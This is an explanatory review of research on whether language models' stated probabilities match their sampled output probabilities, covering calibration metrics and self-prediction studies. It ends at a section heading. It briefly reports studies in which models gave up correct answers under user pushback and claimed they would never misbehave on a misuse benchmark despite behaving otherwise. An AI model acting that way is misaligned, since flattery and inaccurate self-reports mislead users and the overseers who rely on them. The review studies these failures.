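# Do the probabilities that language models state match their output probabilities, and can they be read as rankings?

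## What would it mean for a stated probability to match an output probability?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If you ask a chatbot built on one how sure it is of an answer, it will usually give a figure, such as "90% confident" or "probability 0.18". A *stated probability* is any such figure that a model writes out in its answer. Much of the literature calls this a "verbalized probability". Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced that term in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), where they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach a confidence level to its arithmetic answers.

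A stated probability can take two forms. A *stated confidence* is the probability a model gives that a single answer is correct. A *stated distribution* is a list of several answers, each with its own probability. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompting method of the same name that uses such lists to get more varied output from a model.

The same model also has an *output probability* for every answer, which is how likely it is to give that answer when it runs. The model computes output probabilities whenever it produces text, whether or not anyone asks for a number. It generates the digits "0.18" by the same process as the words around them, and nothing in that process forces the stated number to agree with the output probabilities. Measuring whether they agree requires specifying which output probability to compare and what the stated number was supposed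 to describe.

### From tokens to answers

Models work in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the cycle. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoder then selects one token, often by a random draw from those probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. The *token probability* is the probability that the model gives to the next token, given everything before it:

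$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. Multiplying the token probabilities of a whole response of $T$ tokens gives its *sequence probability*:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of 20 tokens. The probabilities of all these continuations must sum to one, so even a fairly likely response can have a tiny sequence probability.

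People rarely care about the exact wording, though. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, use a question about the capital of Scotland, to which "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." and "It is Edinburgh." are different sequences but the same answer. The *answer-level probability* adds up every sequence that expresses the answer $a$:

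$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C_a} p(y \mid x)$$

where $C_a$ is the set of responses that mean $a$. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) built its measure of a model's uncertainty on this sum. The grouping matters because wording can shift while meaning stays put. In an example from Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, a model gives "urgent review" probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording of the prompt that adds no information, the two phrases get 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the probability of the shared meaning is 0.60 both times.

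The full sum is feasible only for short answers. Lin and colleagues point out that the paraphrases of a complex claim are too many to list and hard to delimit. The practical substitute is the *sampled frequency*, which is the fraction of $N$ runs of the same prompt that produce the answer.

$$\hat{P}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ gives } a]$$

As $N$ grows, this share converges on the answer-level probability, but with few runs it is imprecise. For an answer with a true probability of 0.18, sixteen runs give a standard error of about 0.10, and reducing it to 0.01 takes nearly 1,500 runs. Sampling is also sometimes the only way for an outsider to estimate this probability. Users in an OpenAI developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message from the company's API saying that token log-probabilities "are not supported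 with reasoning models".

### What an output probability depends on

All of the quantities above depend on the prompt $x$ as well as on the model and the answer. This complicates comparisons for a stated distribution, because the model produces its list in reply to one prompt ("give five jokes about coffee with their probabilities"), while the numbers may be about another ("tell me a joke about coffee"). A joke can appear often in the lists but rarely as a single reply, so anyone who compares a stated probability with a frequency has to choose which prompt to measure the frequency on.

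The *temperature* is a setting that makes the random draw more or less adventurous. It raises each token probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to one, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out:

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{w} p(w)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 moves them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 moves them to 0.67 and 0.33. Herbold and Lemmerich even say that choosing a temperature amounts to using a different language model. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments at 0.7, so the frequencies they counted come from a sharpened version of the distribution that the models compute. Unless the model is already certain, a stated number cannot exactly match both the original probability and the sharpened one.

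Then there is reasoning. Many current models write out a line of thought before they answer, and the answer's probability can look very different before and after. Write $z$ for the reasoning. The probability of answering $y$, over all the reasoning the model might have produced, is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines it. Suppose a model reasons its way to 12 in 60% of runs and to 18 in the other 40%. In a run where the reasoning has just concluded "so the total is 18", the token probability of "18" may be 0.99. The answer-level probability of 18 is still 0.40. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, observed this in models that take images as well as text: the probability of the final answer climbed as the reasoning closed in on it, whether or not the answer was right. After reasoning,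 the token probability mostly measures whether the answer fits the text just above it. Repeated runs get round the problem, provided that every run generates its own reasoning from scratch.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, tracked how models' answer distributions change during reasoning. They stopped models every 16 tokens, sampled 16 continuations from each stopping point, and recorded the answers. In one trace, the answer 12 starts out dominant but loses its lead to 18 as the reasoning continues. So "the model's probability for 18" has a definite value only at a specified point in the text.

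Training also affects a model's output probabilities. A *base model* has learned only to predict text. *Post-training*, which nearly every chatbot has gone through, then teaches it to follow instructions and please human raters. One common side effect is *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few typical responses. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a chatbot that tells the same joke in response to five separate requests for a coffee joke. Across the sixteen models that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested, the instruction-tuned versions spread their probability over fewer answers than their base versions did and settled on one earlier. The study compared existing models, so it does not isolate which part of the training is responsible. Because a base model and its post-trained version can have quite different output distributions for the same question,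 a chatbot's stated probability should be compared with the post-trained distribution, which determines what a user would see on a rerun.

### A joke with a stated probability of 0.18

Take a joke of 30 tokens whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.8, which is fairly predictable text. Its sequence probability is

$$0.8^{30} \approx 0.0012$$

or about one run in 800. Now suppose that the model, having listed this joke among five, writes "probability 0.18" beside it. The stated number is about 145 times too large for the sequence. To earn 0.18, the tokens would need a geometric mean of 0.944.

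The model is wrong if the number it states is meant to be the sequence probability. That is the literal meaning of the main prompt in Zhang and colleagues, which defines the number as the probability of "this response given the input prompt (relative to the full distribution)". But the 0.18 could reflect several other quantities that the arithmetic does not rule out.

The stated number could refer to a kind of joke, in any wording. If the model could tell the joke about the latte in therapy in 145 wordings, each about as likely as the one shown, their combined probability would be 0.18. The stated number would then be correct as an answer-level probability.

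A stated probability could be a joke's share of the total probability of the jokes listed. If the five jokes had sequence probabilities of 0.0016, 0.0015, 0.0013, 0.0012 and 0.0011, the one at 0.0012 would have a share of 18%. These shares must sum to one, but the stated probabilities for the five coffee jokes in Zhang and colleagues' illustration are 0.15, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06, which sum to 0.47, so they are not shares of the list as they stand.

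A stated probability could also be a typicality score. One of the prompt variants that Zhang and colleagues tried asks how "representative or typical" a response is. Such scores need not sum to any particular total, and two near-identical jokes could both score 0.9. The geometric mean, a common correction for length, is similar. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give it as $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ and use it to compare responses of different lengths. For the joke it is 0.8, but that doesn't mean any event happens 80% of the time.

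The output probability also depends on the sampling settings. Suppose that at each of the 30 steps the model had exactly two candidate tokens, the joke's at 0.8 and another at 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the joke's sequence probability would rise from 0.0012 to 0.16, close to the stated figure of 0.18. At a temperature of 2, it would fall to about five in a million. Mode collapse can also raise the sequence probability at the same temperature. If the joke's token probabilities had a geometric mean of 0.99, the model would produce it word for word in 74% of runs, and the stated 0.18 would be far too low.

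Comparing 0.18 with 0.0012 shows only that the stated number is not the probability of that exact string under those settings. To show that the number is wrong, one would also have to define the event (this string, or any version of this joke), fix a prompt and a temperature, and then count how often the event occurs.

### Four things a stated probability might be meant to match

The joke example was only about the model's own output. Many stated probabilities are about something else, and researchers mostly check them against four targets.

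The most direct comparison is between a stated probability and the model's own output distribution. If a model writes 0.18 beside an answer, that answer should appear in about 18% of runs of the specified prompt. The model would be predicting its own behaviour, so the number could be perfectly accurate even if every answer were false.

A stated confidence is usually meant to be the chance that the answer is correct, and researchers check it against an answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every run, its output probability for that answer is 1, but its stated confidence should be close to 0. Researchers sometimes use token probabilities as a measure of correctness too, though how well this works is disputed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the two signals are "not interchangeable", since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated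 ones, or the reverse.

A stated number can also track how often an answer occurs in text. Base models learn from text, so text frequency can stand in for what a model learned before post-training. The fourth target is how often an event or opinion occurs in the world, such as the chance of an election result or the share of people who hold a view. Zhang and colleagues compared simulated charity donations with the amounts that human participants in an earlier study had given. Frequencies in text and in the world can differ greatly, because people write about the unusual more than the ordinary.

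In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, 500 times to name a US state, and it named California in about 95% of the runs. They also had it list all possible answers with their probabilities, and averaged the stated distribution over ten trials. The average was close to the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, a large collection of web pages, where California is only one prominent state among several. The output probability of "California" under the plain prompt is therefore about 0.95. The probability that it is a correct answer is 1, since any state will do. Its share of state names in web text is far lower than either. If the question had been where a random American lives, the probability of California would be about 0.12. A single stated probability for California can be a good estimate of one of these numbers and a poor estimate of the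 others.

### Measuring the agreement

For correctness and for events in the world, the standard notion of a good match is *calibration*: of the claims made at 80%, 80% should hold. Formally, if $s$ is the stated number,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, so no single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated. A model that states a probability of 70% for every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, but its numbers don't help identify which answers are wrong. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families.

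*Expected calibration error* (ECE) puts a number on the gap. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, with similar confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the distances by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* skips the bins and takes the mean squared distance between each stated number $s_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

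$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. It reflects both calibration and the ability to tell good answers from bad, so perfectly calibrated numbers can still have a Brier score far above zero.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores calibration and looks at order. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher number, with ties counting half:

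$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect separation.

An example with four answers shows how differently these measures behave. The stated confidences are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first and third answers are correct. AUROC is 0.75, because three of the four correct-wrong pairs are in the right order. The Brier score is 0.275. ECE is 0.25 if all four answers share one bin and 0.45 if each has its own, so the choice of bins can matter a lot. Subtracting 0.25 from every confidence improves the Brier score to 0.2125, reduces ECE with one bin to zero, and leaves AUROC unchanged. If the model had instead stated 0.5 for all four answers, ECE would again be zero, the Brier score would be 0.25, and AUROC would fall to 0.5.

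ECE and the Brier score therefore depend on the size of the numbers, while AUROC depends only on their order. Welch and colleagues prefer measures of ranking, because a system that declines to answer its least certain questions needs only a ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration. The choice seems to depend on the use. A ranking is enough to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human reviewer, but deciding whether to accept a 5% risk of error requires a calibrated probability.

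Checking a stated distribution against another distribution calls for other tools. *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a distribution $Q$ lies from a reference distribution $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{a} P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and it depends on the size of every number. It is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if $Q$ gives zero to an answer that $P$ does not, so a finite value for a list with missing answers depends on what the researchers put in place of the zeros. *Spearman rank correlation* compares order only. It ranks the $n$ answers under each distribution and, where there are no ties, computes

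$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$. It runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Researchers can apply it to single answers as well, as Welch and colleagues do when they correlate confidence with correctness.

The same list can score well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Suppose a model states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four answers, but the answers' shares over repeated runs are 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003. The Spearman correlation is a perfect 1, but the KL divergence of the stated numbers from the sampled shares is 0.77 (with natural logarithms). A user who relied on the stated 0.1 would expect the last answer about 33 times as often as it occurs.

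## Can a model say how often it would give each answer?

A direct test is to ask a model how often it gives each answer to a question, run the question many times from scratch, and compare the stated numbers with the counts. Most published tests differ from this design, which limits what their results can show. In some, the model gives a description in words instead of numbers. In others, it states how likely an answer is to be correct, rather than how often it would give that answer.

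### Describing the answers in words

In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can summarise its own distribution of answers. Suppose a model names Paris as the main city of France about 75% of the time, and otherwise names Toulouse or Marseille. Ideally, it would write that it is about 75% sure of Paris and mention the other two.

Scoring such a summary is hard, because the summary is a single text and the thing it describes is a distribution over texts. Their metric, SelfReflect, starts from the idea that a perfect summary would be exactly as useful for predicting the model's next answer as a large pile of its actual answers. The researchers sample 50 answers from the model and then a fresh one. They hide one word of the fresh answer and have a second model, the judge, fill the gap twice, once with the 50 answers in its prompt and once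 with only the summary. Each attempt gives a probability distribution over possible words, and the score is the average distance between the two:

$$m = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\, W_1\bigl(\, p_J(B_i \mid q, s, B_{-i}),\; p_J(B_i \mid q, a^{(1:50)}, B_{-i}) \,\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s$ the summary, $a^{(1:50)}$ the sampled answers, $B_i$ the hidden word, $B_{-i}$ the rest of the fresh answer, and $p_J$ the judge's distribution. $W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Lower scores are better.

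If a model answers Paris in 75% of runs and Marseille in the rest, a good judge with samples of its answers in the prompt would give "Paris" a probability of about 0.75 as the hidden word. With the summary "It is Paris" in the prompt instead, the judge would give it a probability of nearly 1, and the difference counts against the summary.

In tests, the SelfReflect metric scored good summaries higher than ones with altered facts in 99.8% of cases, and higher than ones that only left out some possibilities in 94.2%. It was less reliable on relative frequencies, scoring a summary with percentages higher than a bare list of the same options in 83% of cases. SelfReflect can therefore compare methods over many questions, but it is a noisy measure of whether the numbers in any one summary are right.

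Kirchhof and colleagues then ran 16 instruction-tuned models on 1,000 questions from each of three trivia and search-question datasets. As a baseline they used the plain answer that results from taking the most probable token at every step. They also prompted each model to summarise all the possible answers, either straight away or after some reasoning. In the last method, the model generated 20 answers, which then went back into its prompt for it to summarise. These are the scores for four of the models, in thousandths:

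| Model | Plain answer | Summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

When these models were asked to summarize their possible answers, the summary described their output distribution no better than a single plain answer did, and usually worse. Four models built for reasoning showed the same pattern. The plain answer is a strong baseline because on many questions a model gives the same answer every time, and the plain answer then describes the distribution perfectly. But the summaries also included answers the model rarely gave. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B produced a summary with several options after reasoning, although its samples contained only one. It listed answers that someone could plausibly give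 but that it almost never gave itself.

### Predicting a choice before making it

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Me, Myself, and π*. In one task, a model predicts a particular word of its own reply, such as the second or third, without writing the reply first. The prompt specifies a temperature of 0, so the model has a single reply to predict rather than a distribution. On 200 prompts, the models in their results table predicted the exact word 38% to 60% of the time.

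Another task is closer to the question of how often a model would choose each answer. The researchers generated 750 ethical dilemmas with two options each, and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. They used three prompts, the first of which has the model reason step by step and finish with a probability for each option. The second asks for the probabilities immediately, without reasoning. The third also forbids reasoning, but tells the model it is about to reason through the dilemma and asks it to "predict exactly how that future version of yourself will conclude". The researchers averaged the probabilities from the first and third prompts over ten runs per dilemma.

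Let $p$ be the reasoned probabilities, $p^*$ the immediate ones and $p'$ the predicted ones. If a model can predict the outcome of its own reasoning, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p')$ should be smaller than $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$. It was much smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Naphade and colleagues conclude that models "latently have access to long-term policy behavior".

That conclusion seems too strong for the question here, because all three numbers, including the target, are stated probabilities. A model that writes 0.7 for option A after reasoning might still choose A in every run, and the experiment did not count choices. The result shows that one stated probability can predict another that the model states after reasoning.

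KL divergence also penalizes extreme probabilities heavily. If the reasoned probability of A is 0.6 and the immediate one is 0.95, the divergence is 0.56 (with natural logarithms). If the third prompt only made the model more cautious, so that it wrote 0.75, the divergence would drop to 0.05 even though the model had no insight into where its reasoning would lead. Checking whether the predictions also put the dilemmas in the right order would help to rule this out.

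### Stated numbers next to sampled ones

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, used both stated and sampled probabilities. Two copies of a model work through a 6×6 maze together. Each has a map with half the cells hidden, so they have to exchange short messages to find the next move. In one version, the message gives the probability the model states for each of the four directions. In another, it gives how often each direction came up in ten independent responses sampled at a temperature of 1.

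The researchers tested stated probabilities on four OpenAI models, with ten attempts at each of 30 mazes, and sampled probabilities on two of them. With GPT-4.1-mini, pairs solved more mazes when they exchanged sampled probabilities than when they exchanged stated ones. With GPT-5.4-nano, pairs did about equally well with either kind, but the two kinds had different errors. Unless all ten samples agreed, the sampled probabilities were highly overconfident about the best move, and the stated ones were more accurate. Shi and colleagues suggest that post-training may have made the model commit too firmly in each run.

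The two kinds of number are clearly not interchangeable. But this doesn't show that the models misjudged their own behaviour, because the prompt asks how likely each move is to be *correct*. A model could be right both to pick "down" in all ten runs and to state 0.7 for it. Shi and colleagues scored each set of numbers against the mazes but did not report directly comparing the two.

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) directly compared models' stated confidence in single words and tokens in translations with the token probabilities and with the entropy at each token, which measures how widely the model's probability is spread over possible next tokens. Two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translated English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian, with 534 test sentences for each language. The researchers elicited confidence in five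 ways, including a number from 0 to 1 for each word, a verbal label from "very uncertain" to "very certain", and a list of doubtful passages.

Marashian and colleagues found "little to no correlation" between the models' answers and their internal measures. The best method, asking for a number for each word, had an average Spearman correlation with token probability of 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.16 for Llama3-70B. No method had a correlation above 0.19 with either internal measure in any language, and some correlations were slightly negative.

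Even a model with perfect access to its token probabilities might have done badly on this test. If a translation model gives equal probability to "large" and "big", each has a token probability of 0.5 and the entropy is one bit, though both words may be perfectly good. A stated confidence near 1 would then be the right answer to the question the model was asked. The researchers also asked for confidence in a separate prompt, without revealing that the translation was the model's own. The stated numbers were coarse too, since all of them were multiples of 0.1 and about 97% of Aya23's word-level numbers were multiples of 0.2. The test does show that nobody should use stated word-level confidence as a substitute for token probability.

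### Would another model have done as well?

A model may correctly say that it would answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France in 99% of runs, but anyone could have guessed that from the question. To show that a stated number draws on the model's own distribution, researchers need to compare it with predictions that cannot draw on it, such as another model's prediction of the first model's behaviour, or a simple guess based on the question or on how models usually behave. If those predictions are just as accurate, the self-report adds no information about the model's behaviour.

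This control matters most when a model's answers are unusual. For instance, a guess based on general knowledge would badly underestimate how often Claude 4 Sonnet picks California when asked for a US state. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models can describe how human survey answers are distributed, but this doesn't require information about how the models themselves answer.

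Some of the best-known evidence for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer lacks, comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character, and fine-tuned a different model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second one did. But GPT-4o predicted Llama 70B's sycophancy (its tendency to go along with a user) slightly better than Llama did, with 76.5% accuracy against 74.5%. The models also failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as a whole movie review.

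That comparison has a subtler problem. A model's general judgements about text will tend to fit its own behaviour better than another model's would, even if it has no special access to itself. Predicting its own behaviour better than a very different model can is therefore weak evidence of such access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test to address this problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Their test comes closest to measuring whether models can report their own output probabilities.

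They took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is the difference in log probability:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure compares the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2" to prompts such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" The study tested how well each of 21 open models' prompted preferences matched the direct preferences of every model in the set, including its own. Some of the models were very similar because they differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

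If models had privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's replies should match those probabilities better than the similarity between models predicts. Song and colleagues found no such effect. A model's replies matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model about as well as they matched its own. No correlation exceeded 0.25, even between a model's replies and its own probabilities. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word in a passage, gave the same result, even on strings of random words, where no correct answer could make the models agree. Song and colleagues note that larger closed models might behave differently.

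In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade and colleagues also found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), without any fine-tuning. They chose dilemmas that divide the judge models, which makes it harder to succeed with one generic answer. But this favourable result looks weaker because their comparison doesn't control for how similar the models are. The other models may have predicted less well just because they were dissimilar. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models do model themselves better than others do, because they share their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of their own processing. An overview, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on privileged access "mixed".

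### Predicting rates of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the broadest test with these controls in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked models to predict rates, such as how often the model would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back, separately for each of many school and university subjects. Then they measured the actual rates. The study covers nine evaluations and nine models, three of which (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) they tested both with and without reasoning. The main measure is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship.

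| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, with a record of its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate analyst model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions, but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
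| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Models' predictions improved when they were given more information, but not when they were asked about themselves. When the researchers compared each set of predictions with every model's behaviour, the predictions fitted the model that made them only 0.02 better than they fitted the others. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models, though the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a small improvement.

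On some evaluations, models behave so alike that there is little individual behaviour to predict. On a test of which subjects are hard for models, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. That share was as high as 97% on evaluations of rule-following in longer tasks with tools, yet self-prediction was still weak. However, the models saw only the opening of each of these tasks, and forecasting a long interaction is hard for anyone.

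These rates cover many situations, so they are not quite the probability of each answer to one prompt. But of these studies, this one comes closest to asking "how often would you do this?", and it has the most demanding controls. Blandfort and Pawar interpret the results as evidence that the models rely on a general theory of how AI assistants behave and have little knowledge of themselves in particular. Self-predictions made with the exact questions still had a small partial correlation of 0.12 after controlling for the other models' average behaviour. That correlation could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also arise because a model interpreted the questions differently from the others.

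### How strict should the test be?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even a properly controlled advantage would not be enough to establish introspection. They set two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means that nobody can produce the report from the input alone. The second is that the report must come from a representation *about* the model's internal state, not just from ordinary processing that depends on that state. All of a model's output depends on its internal states, including its judgment of whether a film review is positive, which nobody treats as a report about those states.

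Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first, researchers had sorted sentences into two classes according to a model's internal activity, and the model could learn to predict the classes from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the sentences' input representations. With the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or beat the model. When the sentences' meaning gave no clue to their class, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common class.

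In the second kind of experiment, researchers insert a pattern for a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything unusual. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any tampering with its activations. Four open models often reported tampering in those trials too. They seemed to detect that something was odd without distinguishing a strange prompt from an altered internal state.

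Singh and colleagues make a strong case against the two experiments they re-ran, at least for the models they could use, which did not include the Claude models from the original tampering study. Their case bears less directly on self-prediction. They accept that the result in *Looking Inward* is consistent with a model simulating its own next steps, which would meet the first condition but not the second. That would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a stated probability matches a sampled frequency, because the second condition concerns what counts as introspection, and a number can be accurate without meeting it.

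A dispute about temperature shows why the first condition is hard to drop. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a report as introspective if an internal state causes it and it describes that state accurately. They therefore count it as introspection when a Gemini model correctly inferred a low sampling temperature from the style of its own text. But anyone with the same text could make the same inference. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore compares a model's report of its temperature with guesses by the same model and by other models that have only the prompt and the sentence. If those guesses are just as good, there is no reason to ask the model about itself.

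### Not having the information, or not reporting it

A stated number can be wrong because the model had no usable information about its distribution, or because it had the information and the number didn't reflect it. Most of the experiments above can't distinguish between these two causes. The maze and translation studies are especially unsuited to doing so, because their questions were about correctness rather than how often the model would give each answer.

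In SelfReflect, almost every model wrote a better summary than the plain answer when the prompt included 20 of its own answers, so the models could describe a distribution when shown samples from it. On the same questions, summaries of samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 88 when the model wrote them and 90 when people did (lower is better). The single-pass summaries therefore failed either because the model lacked information about its distribution or because the prompt did not elicit it. The metric doesn't show which.

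A better way to catch suppressed information is to change who the question is about. On a benchmark of misuse under pressure, the models Blandfort and Pawar tested mostly answered that they would never misbehave. When the models were shown the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.06 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.43 when the researchers asked about AI agents in general. So the models had useful information about which situations were risky but didn't report it when asked about themselves. Because that information was about AI agents in general, the result shows a reporting failure but no sign of private self-knowledge.

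Another possible test is to fine-tune a model a little and see whether its predictions become accurate. If they do, the model may already have had the information and only lacked practice in reporting it, or the training may have put the information there. Naphade and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to begin its replies with certain random labels. Afterwards, it could name its likely first word when they asked, although that question had never appeared in the training. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on a record of its behaviour also changed the behaviour, so its new self-description partly fitted the model as it was before training. Researchers therefore need to measure the behaviour again after training, both in tests like these and when they train models to report how often their own samples agree.

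Blandfort and Pawar suggest why some of these predictions might be easier than others. A property of one reply can be present in the computation that produces it, and training can then connect it to a report, but a rate across many situations isn't present in any single computation. The same reasoning can be applied to answers. When a model answers in one token, it computes the probabilities of all the alternatives just before it writes the answer, so they are available to report. When the answer comes after a page of reasoning, a single run follows only one of the many paths that contribute to the answer's probability. The failure of the models in *Looking Inward* on longer replies is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. For such answers, repeated sampling is safer, and it need not be slow. In Kirchhof and colleagues' tests, generating and summarising 20 short answers took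 about 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 for a plain answer.

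## What do the probabilities in verbalized sampling measure?

Zhang and colleagues released verbalized sampling in October 2025 as a remedy for mode collapse, and the paper later appeared at ICML 2026. The method needs no training and no access to token probabilities. In the standard version, the user asks for several responses, and the model returns a list of entries, each with a "text" field and a "probability" field. In one variant, the model reasons before it writes the list. In another, the user asks for further batches over several turns.

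The idea is that a mode-collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that reply is one particular joke, but for a request for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a varied list with plausible numbers. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that these numbers tend to approximate the distribution that the base model learned from its training text. If that is right, a stated probability of 0.18 describes the model before post-training, and there is no reason to expect the chatbot to give that answer in 18% of runs.

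Most of the paper's experiments can't test this suggestion, because they score the responses and ignore the numbers. For poems, stories and jokes, the researchers collected 30 responses to each prompt, five per call, and measured how much the texts differed in meaning. These are the average diversity scores across models, where 100 is the maximum:

| Task | One response per call | Plain list | List with probabilities |
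|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The plain list accounts for 66% of the improvement for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. Asking for probabilities as well makes the list more varied still, but this is not evidence that the probabilities are accurate.

A donation experiment did use the stated probabilities. The models played people whom a persuader asks to give money to Save the Children, and at each turn they wrote several possible replies with probabilities. In one setup, a program picked a reply with equal chances. In the other, it picked in proportion to the stated probabilities. On average, both setups matched the donations of human participants better than plain lists did, but equal chances gave the closer match for all nine models. The average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap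 between two cumulative distributions, was 0.198 with equal chances and 0.246 with the stated probabilities. The comparison isn't clean, because the models chose how many replies to write in the first setup and always wrote five in the second, but it gives no sign that using the stated probabilities helped.

### Why preference training would sharpen a distribution

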